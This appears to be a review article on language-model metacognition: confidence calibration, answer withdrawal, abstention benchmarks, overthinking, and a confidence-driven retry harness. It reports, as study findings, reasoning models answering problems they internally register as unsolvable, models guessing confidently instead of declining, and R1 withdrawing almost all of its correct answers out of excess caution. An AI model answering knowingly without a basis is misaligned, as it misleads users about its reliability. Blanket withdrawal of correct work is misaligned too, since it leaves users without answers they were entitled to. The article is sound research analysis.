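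Both measures can change just because a model gets better at the questions. If a model always says "90%", its calibration error is 0.30 when it gets 60% of answers right and only 0.05 when it gets 85% right, although its self-monitoring hasn't improved. Discrimination can get worse as accuracy improves. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and doubts 20 of those 40 answers, longer thinking might correct exactly those 20 and leave 20 mistakes that the model doesn't suspect. Its discrimination would then be much worse, even though its user would get 20 more correct answers.

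Psychologists use meta-d′ ("meta d prime") to try to account for differences in skill when they assess confidence ratings. It is the skill level at which ideal confidence ratings would separate right from wrong answers as well as the actual ratings do. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual skill level, d′, gives the M-ratio. Liu and colleagues explain that a ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings capture all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means some of it is lost. The method usually needs questions with a few fixed options, which limits its use on open-ended answers.

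### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on 524 items in six tasks. One item asked which is larger, 0.000999 or 0.00100. In five of the tasks, after each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and then whether to bet that it was right. The main score is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn. A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 30 points, while one that withdraws everything or nothing scores 0.

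The thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen 80B scored +1.5 points, compared with +29.5 for the instruct version, which answers without long reasoning. The thinking version kept at least 95% of its answers. R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, depending on the task, though nearly all of them were right. Cacioli suggests that R1's long reasoning raises enough doubts to make it withdraw on principle. DeepSeek's V3.2, running without extended reasoning, kept 97.8% of its answers on the one task for which Cacioli reports its rate.

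R1's result shows excessive caution, but not whether R1 can recognize its mistakes. R1 scored 100% on four of the five tasks, so it had no wrong answers to withdraw on those tasks. The Qwen result is more informative, but longer thinking may not fully explain it, because the two versions were also trained differently. The thinking version was also more accurate, ranking fourth while the instruct version ranked twelfth, so its remaining mistakes may have been harder to notice.

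Cacioli ran each model on each item only once, so some scores could change on a second run. Cacioli also sorted the models into types, such as "blanket confidence", using cutoffs chosen by convention. Moving the cutoffs by 5 percentage points changes the labels of 9 or 10 of the 20 models. The correlation between the accuracy and self-monitoring scores was 0.16, so the two were almost unrelated, although Cacioli describes their rankings as largely inverted.

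In the sixth task, models first chose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint, or decline. A correct answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, and declining earned a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best withdrawal score, +39.4 points, yet it answered 98.6% of these questions directly. Cacioli takes this as a sign that it monitors itself without regulating its behavior. But answering nearly everything was sensible on questions this easy for Sonnet. It earned 91% of the available credit, and even perfect foresight about when to take a hint would have added only about 4 points.

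### Answering or delegating

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) measures models' confidence by their choices instead of asking how sure they are, because models can imitate the way people express doubt. The approach comes from research on animals, which can show confidence only through what they do. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions. It must then answer each new question itself or give it to the teammate, to get the most right answers for the team. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should hand over the questions it has less than a 60% chance of getting right.

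Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, and so could check whether they passed on the ones they had got wrong. Ackerman controlled for visible clues to difficulty, such as a question's length and topic. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. When Ackerman replaced correctness with a measure of how widely a model had spread its probabilities over the answer options, the best model's correlation reached nearly 0.5.

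The models had some access to their own uncertainty but made limited use of it. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet led its team to a better score than either member would have had alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

Two of Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, played both with thinking turned on and with it turned off. This tests the effect of thinking more directly than comparing different models does. On Ackerman's probability-based measure, the two models seemed to do worse with thinking on. But after thinking, a model tends to assign almost all its probability to one option, which leaves little variation to compare with its decisions. Ackerman points out that the model may have had a signal of doubt earlier in the process.

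The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and a message, sometimes false, that its answer was wrong. It must then give a different answer without seeing its original one. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. When Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer with thinking off, it picked its second choice from the earlier test more often than chance. With thinking on, it didn't, so it may have just been picking an implausible answer.

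### When a finished trace hides doubt

*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case that long reasoning harms self-monitoring. In five experiments with 17 models, larger models reasoned better but were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In some model series, the smallest models did this best. Sha and colleagues attribute this to long, deterministic reasoning traces, which improved performance but made it harder for models to evaluate their own answers. Small models trained on large models' traces acquired the same weakness.

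This could happen because the probability a model gives its answer after a trace mainly reflects how clearly the trace states a conclusion. If a trace on 17 × 24 ends with "340 + 58 = 398", a model that has to state the answer next will give "398" nearly all the probability, just as it would give "408" after a correct trace. That probability reflects little of any earlier doubt about 17 × 4.

The finding may not apply to every kind of question. Liu and colleagues note that Sha and colleagues used only digit-manipulation tasks. A slip in such a task can lead to a wrong result without making the later steps look odd.

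The results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication*, report that a model's token probabilities usually separate right from wrong answers better than the confidence it states in words. A long reasoning trace could reverse this advantage by pushing all the probabilities toward 100%.

Stated confidence also has problems. Liu and colleagues describe research in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and more than 75% of the ratings fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that a stated percentage is another generated token and may reflect how fluent the preceding reasoning was. It hypothesizes that longer reasoning makes a trace more internally consistent, and that the model then reports higher confidence whether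 or not the answer is right.

### Evidence that thinking improves stated confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They compared six open reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, to their non-reasoning versions. After answering, each model placed its confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence.

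That count needs some caution because the main tables give two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, identical results to three decimal places on every set of questions. This is presumably a copying error, and it affects the only one of the six comparisons in which the same model ran with thinking on and off.

The other results on trivia questions are still useful because thinking barely changed accuracy there. A Qwen model trained on R1's output got 72.7% of one set right, compared with 71.8% for its ordinary counterpart. Its calibration error was much lower (0.042 vs. 0.129), but its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.782 vs. 0.769). The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence bands, while the reasoning model spread its ratings more widely. This made the reasoning model less overconfident but not much better at identifying its mistakes.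 In another pair, from the GLM family, AUROC clearly improved as well, from 0.675 for the ordinary model to 0.777 for the reasoning model, with accuracy only a point apart.

Yoon and colleagues also gave ordinary models three examples of long, exploratory reasoning to imitate. This keeps the model the same and changes only how it thinks. On the same trivia set, a Qwen model's AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784 while its accuracy stayed at 70.9%. A GLM model's AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796 while its accuracy rose by less than two points. This is the best evidence that thinking itself can improve discrimination.

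The benefit seems to come from considering alternatives. In one trace, a model correctly identified a figure from ancient Athens as Cleisthenes. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. A factual question may suggest several possible answers, and how plausible the alternatives seem is a clue to whether the first answer was right. A digit-manipulation task offers fewer such clues, which may partly explain why Sha and colleagues found the opposite.

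To find out which parts of a trace mattered, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the traces of the Qwen model trained on R1's output. Cutting the detours and rejected alternatives raised the model's calibration error on the trivia set from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734. The edited trace contained only the case for the final answer, so the model's overconfidence isn't surprising. But the result shows that the model uses what it has written to judge its chance of being right.

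Removing only hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" worsened calibration but raised AUROC to 0.837. Without the hedges, the model placed nearly all its answers in two confidence bands, and those in the higher band were mostly right. The hedges had evidently made the model sound less sure in general but had done little to mark the answers that were likely to be wrong.

### The same model with more thinking

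Reasoning may help a model judge its own answers, but forcing it to reason for longer may not help further. Yoon and colleagues stopped reasoning traces at ten-percent intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence rating each time. The reasoning models' confidence ratings generally improved as the trace went on, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. But when they added "Wait" at the end of the trace to force more thinking, the ratings didn't reliably improve further.

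*Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) found that more test-time computation made models more confident in their correct answers. This helps if a system answers only when its confidence is above some threshold, because it will withhold fewer correct answers. It helps less if confidence in wrong answers rises too.

There is some evidence that longer thinking makes models more confident in their wrong answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) ran models at different reasoning depths and, in one subject area, looked separately at the questions they got wrong at every depth. Accuracy on those questions is zero by definition, so the calibration error equals the model's average confidence. That error rose with deeper reasoning, by 7 percentage points from the low to the high setting for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for a Claude model. People given more time to think also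 tend to report higher confidence, even when their answers stay the same.

We'd need to compare how much confidence rose for right and wrong answers to the same questions to know whether discrimination improved or worsened. If it rises by 10 points for both, the model is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although more of its wrong answers will pass any fixed confidence threshold.

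*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could estimate experts' confidence in scientific statements, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, the model's overconfidence grew from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On statements from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, it grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens. However, a model could overestimate experts' certainty and still have a good sense of when its own answers are wrong.

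### Declining to answer

A model can act on low confidence by abstaining, which means saying that it doesn't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no proper answer. Some lacked necessary information, such as a problem that asks how long a 300-mile drive will take without giving the speed. Others rested on a false premise or had answers that nobody knows. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, where that training is concentrated.

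*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often registered internally that a problem had no solution but answered anyway. This is another case of monitoring without control. Training could easily produce this pattern, because a reward like R1-Zero's can give credit for a guess but never for "I don't know."

These results are for models from 2025 or earlier. More recent figures come from a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model may answer or decline each question. Its net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining doesn't lower the score. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions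 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its net score is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%, and GPT-5's rate at high effort was more than three times as high. By the fall of 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which used revised questions, reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Some recent reasoning models therefore seldom guess when they don't know.

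A model that knows more doesn't always guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. It must have guessed on roughly two-thirds of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its two published figures imply that it got only about 59% right but less than 5% wrong.

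A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing when it is wrong, because declining every question would give it a rate of zero. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that doesn't reason. It probably declined almost every question, much as R1 withdrew almost every answer in Cacioli's test. The net score avoids this problem because a model that always declines gets 0.

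### What effort settings add

Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of thinking time, because they also differ in size, training and knowledge. Running one model at several effort settings is more informative, but Artificial Analysis's headline results include only a few such comparisons. In the September figures, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at the "high" setting and 43 at the next one up. In the later version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67% at its second-highest setting and 68% at its highest. Extra effort near the top of the range made almost no difference on these measures.

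A wider range of effort can matter more. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed an accuracy of 47% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview at low effort and 56% at high effort, a large gain on questions that mostly test recall. But this test counts declined questions as not correct, so accuracy can rise because a model remembers more or because it guesses more often and is sometimes right. Only better recall would be good news about the model's judgment, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two happened.

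Changing the model had a much larger effect than any of the differences near the top of the effort range. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran both models at maximum effort, the hallucination rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher, so it wasn't simply declining more questions regardless of whether it knew the answer. Astra used fewer tokens than Sol across the firm's wider set of tests, so longer thinking is unlikely to explain why it more often declined to answer when it didn't know.

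## Do models think longer when they are unsure?

People usually recheck answers they doubt. A reasoning model's activations and stated confidence both contain some information about which of its answers are doubtful. Models could use this information to decide how long to think, but so far they seem to do so only partly and inconsistently.

### The value of computation

Doubt alone isn't a good reason to keep thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), proposed a rule that also takes account of progress and cost: continue only if the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost of the extra thinking. The value of a further computation is

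(expected value of the best choice afterward) − (value of the best choice now) − (cost)

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each further attempt subtracts 0.05 from the score. If another attempt would raise the chance of being right from 0.55 to 0.70, the expected score would rise by 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, and the model should continue. If the chance would rise only from 0.95 to 0.96, the expected score would fall by 0.04, and the model should stop. It should also stop if the chance would rise only from 0.10 to 0.12. A model that followed this rule would therefore think longest about questions where it was unsure but could still make progress, and would stop early on hopeless ones.

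The improvement has to come from changing the answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a second method, independent of the first, picks the right one 70% of the time. A model that is 55% sure of its first answer should adopt whichever answer the second method picks, but a model that is 95% sure should keep its own answer even if the second method disagrees, so it gains nothing from using that method. A check that ends up confirming an answer may still have been worth making if it had a good enough chance of changing the answer.

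During training, developers can calculate how much a chain of thought helps because they know the right answer. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) measured how much the reasoning raised the probability a model assigned to the right answer, then subtracted a penalty for every token. A model facing a new question has to estimate this gain, which requires monitoring.

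Missing a deadline can also make extra thinking useless, however good the answer is. In a simulated laboratory task in *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model had to accept or reject a sample within 2.1 seconds. In its fast mode, the model rejected the sample. With low-effort thinking, it chose to accept the sample but finished after the deadline, so the system rejected it anyway.

### Confidence and reasoning length in nine models

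Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their confidence before and after solving each of 100 problems involving text, code and images. For the first rating, they told each model to give its gut feeling, from 0 to 1, about whether it knew the answer, without calculating anything. For the second, the model rated how sure it was that its answer was right.

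The study calls the first rating a "feeling of knowing" and the second a "judgment of learning", terms that Nelson and Narens used for human memory. In psychology, though, a judgment of learning is a prediction of future memory performance, as Liu and colleagues explain. Psychologists would use the term "retrospective confidence" for a rating of an answer already given.

Both ratings tracked accuracy in most of the models. For retrospective confidence, the AUROC was 0.873 for GPT-OSS, 0.745 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.655 for Gemma 4, where 0.5 is chance. Calibration was much worse. Despite its high AUROC, GPT-OSS's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 41 percentage points on average. Only Sonnet 4.6 passed all the study's tests of discrimination and calibration.

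Cao and colleagues then compared how much each model wrote on the 30% of problems where it was least confident and the 30% where it was most confident. Models did not consistently reason longer when they were less confident. Anthropic's models often wrote less when confident, which is usually the right choice given the value of further computation, but several open models wrote more when confident.

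The study's title therefore fits the open models better than Anthropic's. Each group also contained only about 30 problems. And low confidence shouldn't always lead to more thinking. One of the nine models, Trinity, solved 4% of the problems. If such a model's estimated chance of success is low however long it thinks, it should stop under the rule. Comparing lengths can't show whether the models allocated their effort well, because it doesn't measure how much they would have gained from thinking longer on each problem.

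Hu and colleagues describe other experiments in which reasoning models distinguished hard problems from easy ones in their early layers and adjusted how deeply they reflected to match, though imperfectly.

### The metacognitive harness

A separate program can act on a model's confidence when the model itself doesn't. Cao and colleagues built one around Sonnet 4.6 and called it a metacognitive harness. Its controller is a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of points. Each point was one of the 100 problems, positioned by the model's two confidence ratings and labeled by whether the model answered correctly.

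On a new question, Sonnet first gives a gut-feeling rating, then solves the problem and rates its answer. The controller converts the two ratings into an estimated chance that the answer is right. If the estimate is high enough, the harness stops. Otherwise, it has Sonnet try again, for up to four attempts in total.

Before each new attempt, the harness gives the model the earlier answers, their confidence ratings and a short reason for each rating, and tells it to try a different method. It hides the earlier reasoning traces so that the model is less likely to repeat a faulty argument. If there are several attempts, a separate agent reads their reasoning and picks one. This agent can't write a new answer, and it doesn't get the confidence ratings.

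The ratings would not have helped much, because they seem to reflect mainly how hard a problem is and carry little information about which attempt went wrong. Retrospective confidence had a standard deviation of 0.270 across different problems, but the median standard deviation across attempts at the same problem was only 0.048.

In one physics problem, Sonnet had to find the resistance of a network of 20 identical resistors. It misread the diagram, got 4*R* and rated its confidence at 0.72. The controller triggered a second attempt, and Sonnet reread the diagram and got the right answer, 2*R*. On an easy programming problem, its confidence rose from 0.30 before solving to 0.99 afterward, and the harness stopped after one attempt.

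Cao and colleagues compared the harness with other ways of using more computation on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning. Every method used Sonnet 4.6 to solve the problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | $0.29 |
| Criticize the answer and revise it | 52.4% | $0.45 |
| Budget forcing (adding "Wait") | 51.5% | $0.67 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | $0.78 |
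| Four attempts, scoring model picks one | 49.8% | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, language model aggregates | 53.7% | $1.42 |

The harness was the most accurate and cost little more than budget forcing. Each additional right answer over a single attempt cost about $5.70 with the harness, about $12 with budget forcing, and about $21 with aggregating four attempts. Criticizing and revising cost only about $4 per additional right answer, so it could be the better choice if a right answer isn't worth much. But that figure may be unreliable, because on one of the three sets of questions this method reportedly cost less than a single attempt, even though it begins with one.

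As we would expect from the rule, the gains came on questions where Sonnet had low confidence in its first answer. Accuracy on those questions rose from 16% to 42%, while accuracy on high-confidence questions fell slightly, from 67% to 64%.

### Do the confidence ratings explain the gain?

The harness makes an average of 2.4 attempts per question, and extra attempts might help regardless of what triggers them. To find out which parts of the harness mattered, Cao and colleagues changed them one at a time in a smaller experiment with 100 questions. One version made the same average number of attempts but retried at random.

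A single attempt got 44% of these questions right, random retries got 45.7% and the full harness got 47.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the harness ran from 37% to 57%, so its 1.3-point lead over random retries could easily be chance. Cao and colleagues conclude that the harness works because confidence directs its retries, but this experiment can't establish that.

The larger experiment is better evidence that performance depends on more than the number of attempts, because the harness beat the aggregation of four attempts while using fewer. But the harness also gave the model the earlier answers before each new attempt and asked it to use a different method. Either change could have helped even if the controller contributed nothing.

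The controller's accuracy when it stopped after one attempt is a clearer sign that it stopped at the right times. Those answers were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the harness stopped at random. The ratings therefore identified answers that needed less work. This is good evidence that they can save computation, and weaker evidence that they raise accuracy for a given amount of it. Running the random version on all 1,859 questions would test the second claim much better.

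### Overthinking on easy questions

*MetaCtrl* (2026) uses the value of computation to define overthinking, which it treats as continuing to reason when the expected benefit no longer justifies the extra computation. Overthinking is easiest to see on easy questions, where a model soon has little left to gain. R1-0528, for example, rechecked its answers more on an easier set of mathematics problems than on harder ones.

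*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) examined this with puzzles, so that software could check every solution a model considered in its trace. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

On puzzles with one to four disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, so its solutions tended to become less accurate as the trace went on. With five to seven disks, they became slightly more accurate. On the easiest puzzles, models without long reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens.

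A model that overthinks may still be able to tell when it has finished. Rewards like R1-Zero's don't penalize extra tokens, so the model may be following a stopping rule that suited its training but doesn't suit users, who pay for those tokens.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested five reasoning models, including R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. As the puzzles got larger, the models wrote longer reasoning traces and their accuracy gradually fell. Near the size at which accuracy dropped to almost zero, the traces started getting shorter, even though the models usually had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

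The researchers saw this as a basic limit on how reasoning models scale. Giving models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or for a checker-jumping puzzle didn't help, even though they then only had to follow its steps.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, mainly objects that the experiment confused failures of reasoning with limits on output. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves. At about 10 tokens per move, the list would be about five times as long as the 64,000 tokens the models could write. In another user's test, a model had cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, several models usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although the test included only a few trials.

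The reply also pointed out that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the crossing is impossible. The original experiment counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Output limits couldn't explain the failures on smaller Tower of Hanoi puzzles either. An eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the models typically made their first illegal or mistaken move around move 40.

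Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found some support for both sides of the debate. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi but requested only a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. Its token use on River Crossing followed difficulty rather than size, peaking on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, which were also the hardest for it.

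The drop in effort could be a sign of metacognition, since a model following Russell and Wefald's rule should think less about a puzzle it has no chance of solving. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that Gemini did something like this, because its tokens per request also fell once the Tower of Hanoi became too hard. But when they had two copies of Gemini work on the puzzle together, the copies kept using many tokens even when they couldn't solve it, often moving disks back and forth in a loop. If Gemini recognized a hopeless puzzle when it worked alone, it didn't use that recognition reliably.

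A model that knew it was giving up could say so. Shojaee and colleagues analyzed only responses in the requested format, which included a list of moves, so they may have excluded some in which a model declined to answer. It would be useful to know how often that happened, and whether models that cut their reasoning short also reported low confidence. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from these results at what puzzle size, if any, the best models of late 2026 begin to think less.

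### Sharing a budget among several questions

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven open reasoning models exams in which they had to decide which questions deserved more work, as a student does when time is limited. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with the points for each question shown, and a single token budget for the whole exam. The model could take the questions in any order and skip some.

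The models mostly worked through the questions in order, with a correlation of 0.68 between a question's position and when they worked on it, where 1 would mean strictly following the page. The number of points a question was worth hardly affected how much they wrote about it. Harder questions got more tokens, but the correlation between difficulty and tokens fell from 0.33 in the shortest exams to 0.11 in the longest. Fan and colleagues interpret this as the models reacting to difficulty rather than planning for it. Once a model is in the middle of a hard question, it keeps going until the budget runs out.

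This lowered scores when the hard questions came first. In one version of the exam, easy questions were worth the most points. Two DeepSeek V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when this exam began with the hardest questions than when it began with the easiest. In the 10-question exams, about a third of all tokens went to questions that the same model had failed to solve when given each one alone with a much larger budget. Telling models to plan made most of them attempt more questions, but they still didn't favor the questions worth more points.

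A student can look at a clock, whereas a model writing one long trace has to estimate how many tokens it has used. Some of these failures may therefore come from losing track of the budget rather than from misjudging the questions. But that can't explain why the models ignored the points, which they had from the start.

Newer models have similar trouble. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on sets of six problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, with a shared budget for each set. They also ran each model on every problem separately with different budgets, and used the results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget. For the six models in the main comparison, this ideal division beat the model's own performance in 71 of 72 conditions and matched it in the other.

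The ideal was chosen using the results of the separate runs, so no model could be expected to match it. A simpler comparison gave each problem a sixth of the budget. With a fairly generous budget and no tools, this equal split beat three of the six models. But it counted a problem as solved if any of several separate attempts succeeded within that share, while the model got only one try at the whole set. The equal split may therefore have done better partly because it had more chances to succeed.

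Models missed some problems that the ideal division of the budget would have solved. When the budget was tight, this was most often because they had spent it on other problems. When it was looser, they more often stopped after making partial progress. Wang and colleagues had seen the same models solve each of these problems on its own, so the failures were probably due more to control than to ability. In another version of the test, models could use tools and saw a running count of their remaining budget. They usually came closer to the ideal, although the tools' feedback may have helped more than the count.

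### Automatic effort settings

By late 2026, commercial models set much of their own reasoning effort, and some can skip reasoning on easy prompts. When a model does reason, it continues until it generates the marker that ends its reasoning. Stopping is therefore another next-token prediction, which the effort setting and training can influence.

Most published measurements compare whole effort settings rather than these individual decisions. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) examined several families of models that offer more than one effort level. In every family, returns diminished sharply beyond a moderate level because token use grew faster than accuracy, and in some cases accuracy fell. The study advises developers to start at medium or high effort on a sample of their own tasks and to go higher only if the gain justifies the cost and delay. Here the developer applies Russell and Wefald's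 rule, once for a whole set of tasks.

Average accuracy at each setting can't show whether a model divides its effort well among questions. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on average and gets 80% of answers right. It might be using 1,000 tokens on every question, or 200 on the easy ones and 5,000 on the few where they help. A better test would cut off or extend the model's reasoning on each question, find the point at which more thinking no longer helps enough to justify the extra tokens, and compare that with where the model stopped.

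## Does longer thinking help a model choose a strategy?

A model that keeps thinking has to decide what to do with the extra tokens, and often the most important decision is which method to use. A model can carry out a method correctly and still have chosen the wrong one. Suppose five shirts take four hours to dry in the sun, and someone asks how long twenty shirts would take. A model might reason that four times as many shirts need four times as long, and answer sixteen hours. The arithmetic is correct, but the shirts dry at the same time, so the answer is still four hours.

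If a model wrongly assumes that drying time grows with the number of shirts, rechecking the multiplication won't help, however many tokens it uses. Once the trace contains "four times as many shirts", the most likely continuation is more multiplication. To find the mistake, the model has to check the assumption, which may not appear in the trace.

### Managing strategies

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "object-level strategies" for ways of solving a problem, such as rules of thumb, stories about causes and formal calculations. People have many of these, and they often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". In the paper's account, metacognition manages these strategies by seeking the inputs they need, resolving conflicts between them and checking whether the outcome is plausible.

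In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist realizes a junior colleague knows more about a patient's history than she does. She consults him (seeking inputs) and has to decide whether to trust his judgment or her own (resolving a conflict). Monitoring outcomes could catch the mistake about the shirts, since few places get sixteen hours of sun in a day.

Johnson and colleagues accept that chain-of-thought prompting is metacognitive in a limited sense, because it instructs a model to interpret its own reasoning and use that interpretation to improve it. But they note that models often make up explanations of their reasoning, and that training usually scores a model's output rather than its choice of strategy. They also suggest that the architecture may be unsuitable for metacognition, since later layers send nothing back to earlier ones within a pass and the model doesn't explicitly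 plan ahead.

This last objection is weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning, because the model reads back its earlier steps. Whether models use those steps to reconsider their methods is an empirical question. Johnson and colleagues focus mainly on problems with no agreed answer, such as a family quarrel about money, but most experiments use problems with right answers, where a badly chosen method is easier to spot.

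### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose a method based on what a problem requires or what it looks like. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the original riddles, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The solution is that the last person took the basket with the egg inside.

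In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one of the six is left. The old trick no longer works, because if the fifth person took the basket with an egg inside, only four eggs would have come out and the basket would still hold two. A model that counted the eggs would detect the problem.

Nine models answered every item ten times, and 100 people answered six items each. The models got 84.9% of the riddles right but 50.7% of the altered versions. People got 50.5% of the riddles right and 80.5% of the altered versions. When models got an altered version wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time.

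Memorization seems to explain part of this. Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. But a model can memorize a riddle and still solve the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet Opus solved 34.6% of the altered versions and Gemini solved 86.0%.

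The experiment can't show whether reasoning models or higher effort would do better, because all nine models ran without extended thinking. The models also had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, while people had no time limit. The results therefore reflect a model's first guess at a method, which more thinking might or might not correct. That guess is also more reasonable than the scores suggest, since problems that ask "How is this possible?" usually do involve a trick. Fascendini and colleagues reply that a model relying on this pattern still isn't checking whether the particular problem has one.

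Thinking can also make a model abandon a good first reading. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a classic rabbit-breeding puzzle, altered so that the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without long reasoning correctly concluded that the population would stay the same, whereas a reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary and gave the familiar Fibonacci sequence. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), misapplied and overgeneralized methods were also a prominent cause of the errors that models made only in thinking mode.

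### How a trace begins

A reasoning model often commits to an approach within its first few words. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee et al., 2026) studied small models trained on a mixture of short, direct solutions and R1's long traces. Models made to begin with "Okay" or "Alright" usually wrote a long trace with many checks. Other openings, such as "To", led to shorter and more direct answers.

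By default, the models often chose the less suitable style. They tended to answer directly when asked for 6 + 3 in base 7 (the answer is 12), and making them start with a word like "Okay" improved performance on such questions by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, they tended to reason at length but did better when they answered directly. Their choice of style correlated more with irrelevant features of the wording than with the structure of the problem.

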